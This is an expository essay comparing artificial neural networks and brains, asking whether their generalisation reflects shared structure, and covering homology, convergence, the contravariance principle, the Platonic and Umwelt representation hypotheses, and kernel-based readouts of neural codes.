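# Whether artificial neural networks and brains share the structure behind inductive learning

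## What it would mean for a network and a brain to share structure

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The trained network often gives good answers on new inputs too. Brains also generalise from examples, and researchers have compared the two since the 1940s. Neuroscientists now use trained networks as models of brain areas, and researchers who study how networks work internally borrow concepts and methods from neuroscience. How far either practice is justified depends on whether networks and brains generalise because they share the same structure or merely arrive at similar results.

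Suppose someone who has never eaten a mango buys four. The two soft red ones are sweet, and the two hard green ones are sour. She now expects soft red mangoes to be sweet. This is inductive learning, which means forming a rule or expectation from examples and applying it to new cases. Next she sees a mango that is soft and green. Her examples don't settle whether it will be sweet, because "soft ones are sweet" and "red ones are sweet" fit all four equally well. If she expects it to be sweet, something made her prefer the rule about softness. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples.

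The definition leaves open where the bias comes from. Her bias might come from years of eating plums and pears, or from the way her brain codes colour and touch. A network's might come from the layout of its connections, its starting weights or its training procedure. So two learners could make the same guess about the green mango for unrelated reasons, which is the main source of difficulty in the subject.

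When she looks at the mango, some cells in the visual areas of her brain fire more and others less. That pattern of activity is those areas' representation of the mango. A network given a photograph of the same mango also has a representation, a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit in a layer (a group of units that takes its input from the group before it). Each pattern can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per cell or unit. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in this space, responds to. Redness might have its own unit, or it might correspond to a mixture of many units, none of which tracks redness alone.

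### Homology and convergence

Biologists distinguish homology, which is similarity due to common descent, from convergence, which is similarity that two systems reached independently because they faced similar demands.

The anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". The standard example, also used in *Cognitive Homology* (Murphy, 2012), is the mammalian forelimb. A human arm, a cat's foreleg, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing look different and do different jobs, but all four derive from one limb in a common ancestor. Biologists can rarely examine that ancestor, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as the position of the wrist bones, which in all these animals sit between the two bones of the forearm and the bones of the hand. Other evidence includes a long series of intermediate forms, or a shared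 feature so peculiar that it is unlikely to have evolved twice.

The camera eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and squid are the usual example of convergence. Both have a lens that focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, yet the last common ancestor of the two groups had no image-forming eye. But their retinas differ. In vertebrates, light crosses several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, while in squid it reaches them directly. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, measured gene activity in 98,537 single cells and found only four cell types in the squid's retina, compared with 26 major cell populations in the optic lobe, the part of the brain that receives the retina's signals. Vertebrates do much of their early visual processing in the retina. Squid seem to do the corresponding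 work in the outer layer of the optic lobe, which the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal called the "deep retina" a century ago.

Even this textbook case is only partly a case of convergence. More than 60% of the gene transcripts active in an octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes that descend from the same ancestral genes. The gene *Pax6* helps build the eyes of both insects and vertebrates, but *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* points out that the gene is older than either kind of eye and that each lineage put it to use separately. *The new biology*, a review of evolutionary biology, says that "some parts of eyes are homologous and some parts are not". Whether two eyes are homologous is therefore too coarse a question, and the same will be true of whether a network is like a brain.

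Even between brains, it can be hard to tell whether similar circuits share an origin. In the 1960s Harvey Karten described similar processing circuits in the forebrains of birds and mammals. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, the similarity led him to propose that the circuit was homologous, meaning inherited from the common ancestor of both groups. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes that ancestor as a lizardlike creature that lived 320 million years ago. More recently, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, a study of chicks, geckos and mice, found that the neurons of these circuits arise at different times in development and in different brain regions, although the finished circuits are equivalent in structure and function. This is good evidence that the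 circuits evolved independently, but not proof, because homologous structures can also develop in different ways. The neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord grow, is homologous in fish and mice although it forms quite differently in each. Still, Karten's inference from similar circuits to common descent now looks mistaken, even though he was comparing real neurons in related animals.

Some philosophers have applied homology to mental capacities. Paul Griffiths argued that psychologists should classify emotions by descent rather than by function, because similarities due to descent have greater causal depth, meaning that they extend further into the underlying mechanisms. Insect and bird wings both support flight but have less in common the more closely one examines their parts and development, while a bat's wing and a human arm still match at the level of bones and tissues. If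 fear in rats and fear in humans are homologous, a finding about the mechanism of one is a fair guide to the other.

An obvious objection is that homology is sameness regardless of function, while mental capacities seem to be defined by their function. Murphy takes up a reply from the philosopher Alan Love, who separates what a part does by itself from what it is for. A heart's activity is beating, which has its own sequence of contractions whatever the body uses it for, and its use is pumping blood. On this view, the activity can be homologous even if the use varies. Murphy's example from the brain is Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that is active when people process syntax and when they think about musical structure. Its own activity might be the same in both cases.

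Convergence can produce deep similarities, so Griffiths's argument is less of a problem for learning about brains from networks than it would be if convergent likeness were always shallow. Tunas and certain deepwater sharks have evolved separately for about 400 million years, and both swim fast and without pause. They are alike in body shape, in the fine organisation of their muscles and in the mechanics of their stroke. Common descent gives researchers a reason to expect deep similarity before they have looked. Without it, they have to check for similarity at each level.

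### Borrowed, copied or reached independently

Artificial networks and brains have no common ancestor, so a visual cortex and an image classifier, for example, cannot be strictly homologous. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) trace the human brain back through Darwinian selection to animals as simple as sponges, and describe AI systems as products of a cultural evolution that people direct. They raise the question of "analogy rather than homology" in connection with consciousness, but the point applies to any capacity.

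That does not establish convergence, because networks descend indirectly from brains in two ways.

The first runs through the people who design networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron, based on what physiologists then knew about excitable cells. In the notation of Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, its rule is

$$S_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \omega_{ij} S_j(t) - \theta_i\Big).$$

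Here $S_j(t)$ is 1 if unit $j$ is firing at time $t$ and 0 if it is not, $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold. The function $\sigma$ returns 1 for a positive argument and 0 otherwise, so unit $i$ fires when its weighted input exceeds the threshold. Present-day networks mostly keep the weighted sum but replace the step function $\sigma$ with another nonlinear function. McCulloch and Pitts modeled their units on neurons, so it is unsurprising that networks and brains both consist of units that add up weighted inputs.

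Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, also draw on neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to bars of light at particular angles, and later work traced how areas further along combine these fragments into shapes and objects. Early artificial networks copied this hierarchy, and convolutional networks inherited it. They apply small filters across the whole image and pass the results up through a stack of layers. Training, however, determines what the individual units in those layers respond to, and Solé and Seoane describe the units' resemblance to biological neurons as arising "not so much by design".

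Borrowing of this kind can carry over an inductive bias. Wang (2020), in *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology*, compares a network's architecture to what evolution fixes in a brain before any experience, and counts the architecture as a source of the network's bias. But designers could borrow only what scientists had understood and written down about the brain, which was a heavily simplified picture. The historian of science Matthew Cobb, interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025), holds that nervous systems are nothing like artificial networks. His view is compatible with designers having copied a few coarse properties of the brain.

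The second line of descent is through the training data. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. Farisco and colleagues allow that one might regard this as a form of cultural acquisition. Asked about the green mango from the earlier example, a language model may well answer that it is probably sweet if it is soft, but plenty of people have written that softness is the sign of a ripe mango. The model's answer would then match the human one because it reproduces a human conclusion, so the match is no evidence that the model would have picked softness over colour from four examples.

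Photographs reflect both human choices and the scenes they show. People choose what to photograph, tend to put it in the middle of the frame, and write the labels from which many networks learn, so a network's categories may be copied from human ones. But the edges and shadows in a photograph come from the scene. Solé and Seoane cite an analysis of natural images in which edge-detecting filters were the simplest and most salient features. If a network trained on photographs and an animal both develop edge detectors for that reason, human influence on the data explains little of the similarity.

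How much the data determine a network's representation is an empirical question. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, claims in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* that, among reasonably good architectures, data and training matter much more than the architecture. He takes this to suggest that many different systems must go through similar computations to handle language. But if the data matter most, the first explanation to exclude is that networks copied the shared structure from data that brains produced.

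Similarity between a network and a brain can be borrowed from neuroscience, copied from human data or reached independently, and only the last is convergence. Current usage is looser. Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, extend the biological term to artificial systems and argue that parallels are informative because the two kinds of system differ so much. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which compares 630 models with human brain scans, also uses the term convergent evolution. In an account published by Weizmann USA, Rafael Malach compares the way brains and a deep network encode faces with aeroplanes and the wings of birds and insects. Some pioneers of flight had studied birds closely, so the resemblance between aeroplanes and birds may itself be partly borrowed.

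Two systems can be made of very different materials without having developed their similarities independently. To show independence, researchers would have to rule out the other explanations by testing whether the similarity persists in networks whose designs borrow less from the visual cortex, and in networks trained on recordings that nobody composed or labelled. A single image classifier may well have all three kinds of similarity: a hierarchy borrowed from the visual cortex, categories copied from human labels, and edge detectors it developed independently.

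### Where shared structure could lie

Wang describes the analogy most people have in mind when they compare a network to a brain. The architecture corresponds to brain areas and the pathways between them, units to neurons or groups of neurons, and weights to the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Networks and brains might be alike in at least five ways, and this working analogy covers only some of them.

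1. Wiring, meaning which parts connect to which. Anatomists trace it in brains, and in a network the designer lays most of it down in advance.
2. The learning rule, meaning how each connection changes with experience. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error at the output. What synapses do is a question for physiology.
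3. The geometry of representations, meaning which inputs evoke similar patterns of activity and which evoke different ones. A ripe mango might lie close to a ripe peach and far from a tennis ball in both systems. Researchers compare brain recordings with network activations to find out, though the scores they use need careful reading.
4. Single units and circuits. A particular unit might respond to the same feature as a particular neuron, or a small group of connected units might carry out the same steps as a group of neurons.
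5. Generalisation behaviour, meaning what the learner does with the soft green mango, and which mistakes it makes. Experiments can test this without opening up either system.

Similarity in one of these places does not in general imply similarity in another. Inferring similar internals from similar behaviour is the most tempting of these steps and the easiest to refute. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) write $f(x)$ for a system's internal representation of an input $x$ and $g(f(x))$ for the resulting behaviour. If a second system, with $f'$ and $g'$, behaves differently, then its representation or the way it uses that representation must also differ. If the two systems behave identically, $f$ and $f'$ may still differ, because many internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Feather and colleagues therefore want researchers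 to test behaviour and representations separately.

Wiring is no more reliable a guide. Wang notes that biological circuits with very different parameters can behave identically. Farisco and colleagues similarly note that different experiences can leave developing brains with different patterns of connection that support the same abilities. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* describes how the forebrain circuits of birds and mammals also differ in some of their connections. In birds, the neurons that receive sensory input project directly to the striatum, a region involved in preparing movement.

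Two systems can also have the same geometry without having matching units. For example, one unit might respond with 1 to red mangoes and 0 to others, while a second unit does the same for softness. Four mangoes, one for each combination of colour and softness, then form the corners of a square in activity space. Rotating the square by 45 degrees preserves every distance between mangoes, so the geometry is identical, but each unit now responds to a mixture of colour and softness, and neither has a counterpart in the first system. If every unit in one system had an exact partner in the other, the geometries would have to match, but a few matching units don't guarantee this.

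Published claims of likeness usually concern one or two of these places, and the word "convergence" in a title rarely shows which. *Brain-AI convergence*, for example, lists four correspondences between AI systems and the brain, including learning from prediction errors, and puts all four at the level of algorithms. All four could hold even if no unit in the network resembled a neuron and the network disagreed with people about the green mango.

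## Arguments for and against expecting convergence

Networks and brains do not share an ancestor, so common descent gives no reason to expect deep similarity between them. Several researchers have argued that there is another reason to expect it, either the way both systems learn or the difficulty of what they learn to do.

### One family of fitted models

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues from three premises that brains and artificial networks generalise in the same way because they belong to one family of models.

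1. Both systems are over-parameterised, meaning that they have far more adjustable connections than a compact description of the task would need. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds roughly 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or about 300 million in all.
2. Both adjust these connections step by step to serve an objective, using a dense sample of a structured world.
3. A system that does this can generalise by interpolation. It places each new case among similar past cases, without learning the rule that produced them.

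To illustrate the third premise, they trained a small network of about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, with $x$ between −5 and 5, and then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as good as the sine function's inside the training range but badly wrong outside it. Next they retrained the network on 30,000 points from the whole range, using a curve that followed the sine wave in the middle and wandered at random elsewhere. The network now predicted new points well everywhere, while the sine function would have failed over most of the range.

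Having many parameters does not guarantee that a network will generalise. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that an image classifier could memorise randomly shuffled labels almost perfectly, but it then failed on new images. With the correct labels, the same network generalised. Only the match between images and labels had changed, so Hasson and colleagues attribute the difference to structure in the world rather than to anything in the network. They argue that generalisation also requires wide sampling, a suitable objective and regularisation, meaning some pressure against fitting every accident of the data.

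On this account, the shopper with four mangoes relies mostly on the thousands of fruits she has already eaten when she judges the soft green one. Those fruits supply most of her inductive bias, so a network with similar experience should make a similar guess.

For brains, the premise about dense sampling is doubtful. Hasson and colleagues cite an estimate that a child hears several million words a year. GPT-2, the language model they discuss, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, which would take many centuries to hear at that rate. The comparison is rough, because a child also sees, touches and gets corrected, but the gap is large enough that the child could be relying on something besides dense sampling.

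Brains and artificial networks could both be direct-fit models, as Hasson and colleagues argue, and still have no features in common. They grant that the two differ in architecture, learning rule and objective, and that there is no single correct way to fit the world. If both are direct-fit models, though, both should do badly outside the range of their experience. Hasson and colleagues expect a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces to do poorly on East Asian ones, much as people are worse at recognising faces from groups they rarely see. They also predict that a network trained on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would behave more like a human than one trained on eight million.

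### A general learner in the cortex

The universal learning hypothesis, as its proponents set it out in the mid-2010s, holds that evolution fixed very little in the cortex before learning began. On this view, the genome supplies a learning procedure, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies the rest. The rival view, evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made influential, treats the mind as a collection of specialised and largely innate mechanisms.

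If the cortex is a general learner, it gets its representations from data, as a trained network does, and similar data should produce similar representations. If it is instead a set of evolved modules, its structure comes from a history of natural selection that networks don't share.

Proponents of convergence offer two main premises. The first is that the genome can specify every connection in a nervous system of a few hundred neurons, but is too small to do so for a human brain with some 100 trillion synapses. The second is that cortex can take on a different function when its input changes. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting signals from ferrets' eyes into the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with that area, though less well than normal. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues found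 that blind people who echolocate process the echoes largely in what is usually visual cortex.

Critics reply that the same brain regions perform the same functions in almost everyone, and often across species. Damage to one region can cause a lasting and specific deficit, such as an inability to recognise faces, whereas a general learner should be able to relearn the lost ability using other regions. Many mammals behave in complex ways from birth. The rewired ferrets still had their visual areas, so the signals may have reached them.

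Proponents answer that a region's position determines its input, so the region nearest the incoming visual signals becomes visual in every individual. Damage destroys learned abilities as well as innate ones, so lesions don't favour either view, and many patients do recover with time. In the ferrets, electrodes recorded the visual responses in the auditory cortex itself.

The reply about the ferrets is convincing, and the one about position explains why the map is so regular. Proponents of the hypothesis have more trouble explaining behaviour at birth. They have to attribute it to the innate circuits they allow for, and the more behaviour those circuits explain, the less distinctive the hypothesis becomes. The ferret experiment also doesn't show that cortex is a neutral learner, because visual and auditory cortex share a layout that may carry an inductive bias tuned by evolution.

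Proponents also point out that many different learning algorithms produce edge detectors like those in the visual cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. This supports convergence of representations, but it also means that finding edge detectors in both a network and a brain is not evidence that the two share a learning rule.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

In 2024 Cao and Yamins gave a reason to expect convergence that does not depend on how either system learns. Their contravariance principle states that, for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. For example, a person can sort four mangoes by colour or by softness, but cannot rely on colour to sort every fruit in a market all year round. Brains solve hard tasks, so networks that solve the same tasks should resemble them.

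Cao and Yamins left the principle informal, with no measure of difficulty or of how many solutions a task has. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make one version precise and prove it. They compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer. Let $z^A(x)$ be the list of inputs to the units in a layer of A when the network receives $x$, before each unit applies its nonlinear function. The layers are weakly aligned if a single linear map plus a constant turns A's list into B's:

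$$z^B(x) = T z^A(x) + a \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A and B are strongly aligned if every unit in A has its own partner in B with the same activity, up to a change of scale.

Weak alignment does not normally imply strong alignment. The square of mangoes and its rotated copy, described above, are weakly aligned although no unit in one matches a unit in the other. But suppose each unit applies the function $\max\{t, 0\}$, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its output then has a kink where its input crosses zero. In the original system, the kinks occur where redness or softness crosses zero, and in the rotated system they occur where mixtures of the two do. No linear map can remove a kink, so the next layers will not be weakly aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, the units that matter must match one to one.

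Here, a unit matters if its input falls on both sides of the kink in its activation function across the data, and the next layer uses its output. The difficulty $m$ of a task, for a given layer, is the smallest number of such units with which any network of that design can bring its error below a chosen limit. If A's layer has $d$ units and A's error is below that limit, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units have a partner in B. For example, if a task needs at least 80 of the layer's 100 units, at least 80% of them must have a partner in B.

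According to a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit's contribution duplicates or cancels those of others, then the layer before must be strongly aligned, and so on back towards the input. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights. In transformers, the design behind most large language models, the matching of components holds inside each block but not in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

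Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable" if both systems are minimal and learning doesn't steer them towards the exceptional cases. They leave open whether brains meet either condition. Minimality is hard to reconcile with the direct-fit argument, whose first premise is that brains have more connections than they need. Exact copies of a unit aren't a problem, because the theorems treat them as one unit, but the brain may be redundant in other ways. Ordinary trained networks aren't strictly minimal either. Even so, Thobani and colleagues found in 2025 that image classifiers of one design, trained from different random starting weights, came close to weak alignment at every layer before the nonlinear step. So the conclusion may roughly hold even without strict minimality, at least between networks of the same design.

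The backward theorem also assumes more than equal accuracy. Two classifiers can label every photograph correctly but give quite different scores to the wrong labels, in which case their last layers are not necessarily weakly aligned.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained for different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and the networks come to model whatever casts them.

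They characterise a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between a system's responses to every pair of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

where $f(x)$ is the pattern of activity for input $x$. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' responses to the same inputs are organised alike, and Huh and colleagues measure it by comparing kernels. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were more alike, and better language models aligned more closely with vision models. Later work, including *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), disputes how much such scores show.

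Huh and colleagues explain convergence with three premises. The first is that each task rules out some representations, so fewer of them suit many tasks than suit a few. This is the contravariance argument applied to the number of tasks instead of their difficulty. The second is that a larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. The third is that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and larger ones do so more strongly. This premise is needed because extra capacity alone would also give a network more ways of reaching the same answers. If all three hold, large general-purpose networks should end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues extend the argument to brains because brains face the same problem of extracting structure from images, sounds and text.

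None of this yet implies that the networks converge on reality. For that, Huh and colleagues offer a proof about an idealised world, a sequence of discrete events $z$. Cameras and writers observe the events, and each kind of observation is one-to-one, so that it loses nothing. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its kernel becomes

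$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c,$$

where $P$ describes which observations occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ turn up together than they would by chance. One-to-one observation leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a network that sees only images and one that reads only text arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant. Colour offers a real case. Similarities between colours that Huh and colleagues computed from neighbouring pixels in photographs, and others that language models had learned from text, both roughly matched the similarities people perceive.

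The proof covers only the geometry of representations, so two networks could share this kernel without having a single matching unit. It also assumes that observations lose no information, which is not true of real senses and sentences. Huh and colleagues note that no description fully conveys the experience of watching a total eclipse, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. They suggest that when two inputs carry different information, the amount they share limits how closely their representations can align. Consistent with this, language models aligned better with vision models when captions were longer. Still, alignment reached only 0.16 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap reflects noise or real disagreement. They expect no convergence from systems built for one narrow purpose, and they acknowledge that some convergence may result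 from researchers trying to build systems that imitate people.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no agreed account of what models supposedly converge on, and that a measured representation depends on the test inputs as well as the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity occurs for mangoes and sometimes for peaches, its correlations with the world can't determine whether it represents mangoes, with some mistakes, or represents mangoes-or-peaches. Comparing kernels has the same problem, since two systems could have similar kernels without representing the same things. The paper suggests a more modest reading, on which models share statistics of whatever generates their observations. This reading drops the claim about reality itself but is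 enough for comparing networks with brains.

### Same performance, different mechanism

A clockwork clock and a digital clock can look alike and show the same time, but opening one won't show you how the other works. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for cases like this, where different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin (2023) use the clock example in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* to criticise how neuroscientists draw conclusions about brains from artificial neural networks.

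Researchers often report that a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data and conclude that it does what humans do. This would be valid if every model that correlated with human data did what humans do, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes that about something as complex as a brain. Researchers can defend the reverse implication, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what humans do. Inferring from this implication and an observed correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

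Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat success and failure unequally. A network may classify a panda as a gibbon after changes to the image that no person can see. If $P$ implied $Q$, this failure to do what humans do would mean that the model did not correlate with human data. Researchers instead conclude that the network needs different training or an added mechanism.

As a point of logic this is right, but science seldom proceeds by deduction. Guest and Martin themselves observe that inference to the best explanation has the same form as the fallacy. What such an inference needs, they argue, is support from facts about the case. Chemists can generalise from the melting point of one sample of an element because all samples of an element are alike, and they can't do so from one lump of wax because waxes vary in composition. One can put the requirement in terms of probability.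 Let $S$ be the claim that a network and a brain share a mechanism, and $M$ the observation that they match in performance. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(\text{not } S \mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid \text{not } S)},$$

where $P$ now stands for probability. A match is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely without a shared mechanism, so that $P(M \mid \text{not } S)$ is small. Multiple realisability is a reason to think it may be large. Contravariance, if true, makes it small for hard tasks, and so it is the right kind of fact to support the inference. The clocks are no counterexample, because telling the time is an easy task and should have many solutions.

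Yamins and Nayebi's work only partly answers the objection. They count solutions among layered networks whose units apply one of two nonlinear functions to a weighted sum. But networks and brains, like clockwork and digital clocks, differ in both what they are made of and how they work. Brains have many types of neuron, inhibitory connections within areas and feedback between areas. A proof that solutions are scarce within one design doesn't show how many exist in others. The theorems also compare finished networks, so even a perfect match between units would not show that the two systems had learned in the same way.

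### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Universality is the claim that capable learning systems arrive at the same representations whatever their design. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) treat the Platonic hypothesis as the leading example of this claim. They accept that networks and brains often align, but argue that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops, including its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red. A network's constraints are its architecture, training data and objective. On this hypothesis, systems align to the extent that their constraints overlap.

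One argument against Universality is that when two systems only partly align, the differences between them are systematic and often useful. A single best representation would not explain this, because each departure from it would be an error, and different systems' errors would be unrelated.

The evidence against convergence comes from comparing species, people and networks. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons tuned to the stars, which it uses as a compass. Sharper vision is not always better, since a person would need a brain about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as finely as its centre. Among people, learning to read can produce a new specialised brain region, and so can playing Pokémon extensively in childhood. Networks also differ from humans in systematic ways, for example in how much they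 rely on texture. Bosch and colleagues add that models rarely reach the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how noisy the brain measurements are. The models must therefore be missing something that people's brains have in common.

Bosch and colleagues argue that researchers have found so much alignment because nearly every model in these studies comes from a human-centred sample. They point to the use of human photographs and labels, the brain-inspired designs, and the fact that most of the models are convolutional networks or transformers. The brain recordings usually come from people who lie still and look at static pictures. Researchers may have found one cluster of similar systems and mistaken it for the only one. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers some support from language models. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, untrained models with random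 weights averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Shared architecture can therefore make networks look alike before they have learned anything, and in this case training made them less similar.

Evidence from other species weakens the Platonic hypothesis less than Bosch and colleagues suggest. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they expect differences where the senses supply different information. The claim therefore doesn't cover a mantis shrimp, which performs few tasks well and whose senses supply different information from human senses. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations, but nobody can test this prediction on bees.

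In their evidence from networks, Bosch and colleagues list random starting weights among the sources of systematic difference. But two networks that differ only in their starting weights have the same architecture, data and objective, so the Umwelt hypothesis gives no reason for them to differ. Their differences look more like the noise that Universality predicts. The Umwelt hypothesis may also be too flexible. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal, and they would explain these by constraints that every animal shares. After the fact, almost any pattern of similarity could be attributed to some overlap in constraints. The hypothesis becomes testable once its supporters say beforehand which constraints matter and how much.

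### Observations that would separate the views

Both the Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses predict that image classifiers will align with the human visual cortex, so more reports of this alignment would not help decide between them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis: language models should match brain recordings better as they grow, as they train on more tasks, and when they learn from images as well as text. A failed prediction would count against the Platonic hypothesis, but successful ones would not favour it over the Umwelt hypothesis as long as the extra tasks and images also came from people.

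A better test would use networks whose constraints are far from human ones. Researchers could train some on echoes recorded from a bat's position, with a bat's tasks, and then make them larger and give them more data. If Universality is right, their representations should keep approaching those of networks trained on human photographs. If Bosch and colleagues are right, alignment should level off, and the bat-trained networks should match recordings from bats better than recordings from people. Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis could also explain a plateau, because echoes and photographs carry different information. Researchers could rule out that explanation by keeping the input the same and changing only the task, though the tasks would have to be varied enough to count as general.

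The remaining differences are also informative. Suppose a laboratory trains ten networks under one set of constraints and ten under another, each from its own random start. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, the networks in each group should all differ from the other group in the same direction. If each network differs in its own way, that favours a common optimum with noise around it.

Under the contravariance principle, independently trained networks of the same design should grow more alike as the task gets harder. The principle can apply to brains only if the same happens across designs, so it needs to be tested on pairs such as a convolutional network and a network with feedback loops whose units communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do. If those two solve the same hard task equally well but their units do not correspond, then solutions are scarce only within a design, and Guest and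 Martin's objection still applies to the comparison with brains.

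## The mathematics of inductive bias in neural codes

A network and a brain can share the geometry of their responses without having matching units. Whether they then generalise alike depends on how the rest of each system learns from those responses. For one simple kind of learner, the responses provably affect generalisation only through their geometry.

### A readout on a fixed code

In *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) consider a population of $N$ neurons that responds to a stimulus $\theta$ with a pattern of activity $r(\theta)$. This mapping from stimuli to patterns is the neural code. A readout neuron receives input from the whole population and learns to produce a target output $y(\theta)$, such as 1 for something appetising and −1 for something to avoid. Only the readout's weights, $w$, change during learning.

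They change by the delta rule, which dates from 1960. Given $P$ examples $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^P$, each step changes the weight from neuron $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} r_j(\theta^\mu)\,\big(y(\theta^\mu) - w \cdot r(\theta^\mu)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the readout's error on example $\mu$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A weight therefore changes most when the error is large and its neuron is active.

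If the weights start at zero, each step adds some multiple of every example's activity pattern to $w$. So however long learning lasts, $w$ remains a weighted sum of those patterns:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \alpha_\mu\, r(\theta^\mu).$$

The readout's output for a new stimulus is $w \cdot r(\theta)$. Substituting the sum for $w$ gives

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \alpha_\mu K(\theta^\mu, \theta), \qquad K(\theta, \theta') = \frac{1}{N}\, r(\theta) \cdot r(\theta').$$

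Here $K$ is the kernel from the Platonic hypothesis divided by the number of neurons. The coefficients $\alpha_\mu$ depend only on this kernel and the examples' targets. Learning stops when the outputs on the examples fit their targets as closely as possible. Those outputs are sums of kernel entries weighted by the coefficients, so $\alpha = K^{+}y$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the examples' kernel table and $y$ is the list of targets. The readout's predictions therefore depend on the neurons' responses only through the kernel.

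Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose they respond with (1, 0) to a soft red mango and (0.8, 0.6) to a soft green one, and the readout learns to output 1, for sweet, on the red mango. The second neuron is silent during training, so only the first neuron's weight changes, and the weights end up at (1, 0). The output for the green mango is then 0.8. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.14, 0.99). Both neurons now respond differently, and the first, which responded strongly to both mangoes, hardly responds to the green one. But the readout now learns the weights (0.71, 0.71), and its output for the green mango is still 0.8, because rotation preserves inner products. If the green mango instead evoked (0, 1) in the original code, its inner product with the red mango's pattern would be zero, so the output would be zero and the readout would have learned nothing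 about green mangoes from the red one.

Bordelon and Pehlevan did the same with recordings of about 20,000 neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex as it looked at striped patterns (gratings) at different angles. They applied a random rotation to the whole code, which scrambled the neurons' preferences for particular angles. Readouts trained on the original and rotated codes learned the same function and made the same errors, however many training examples they were given.

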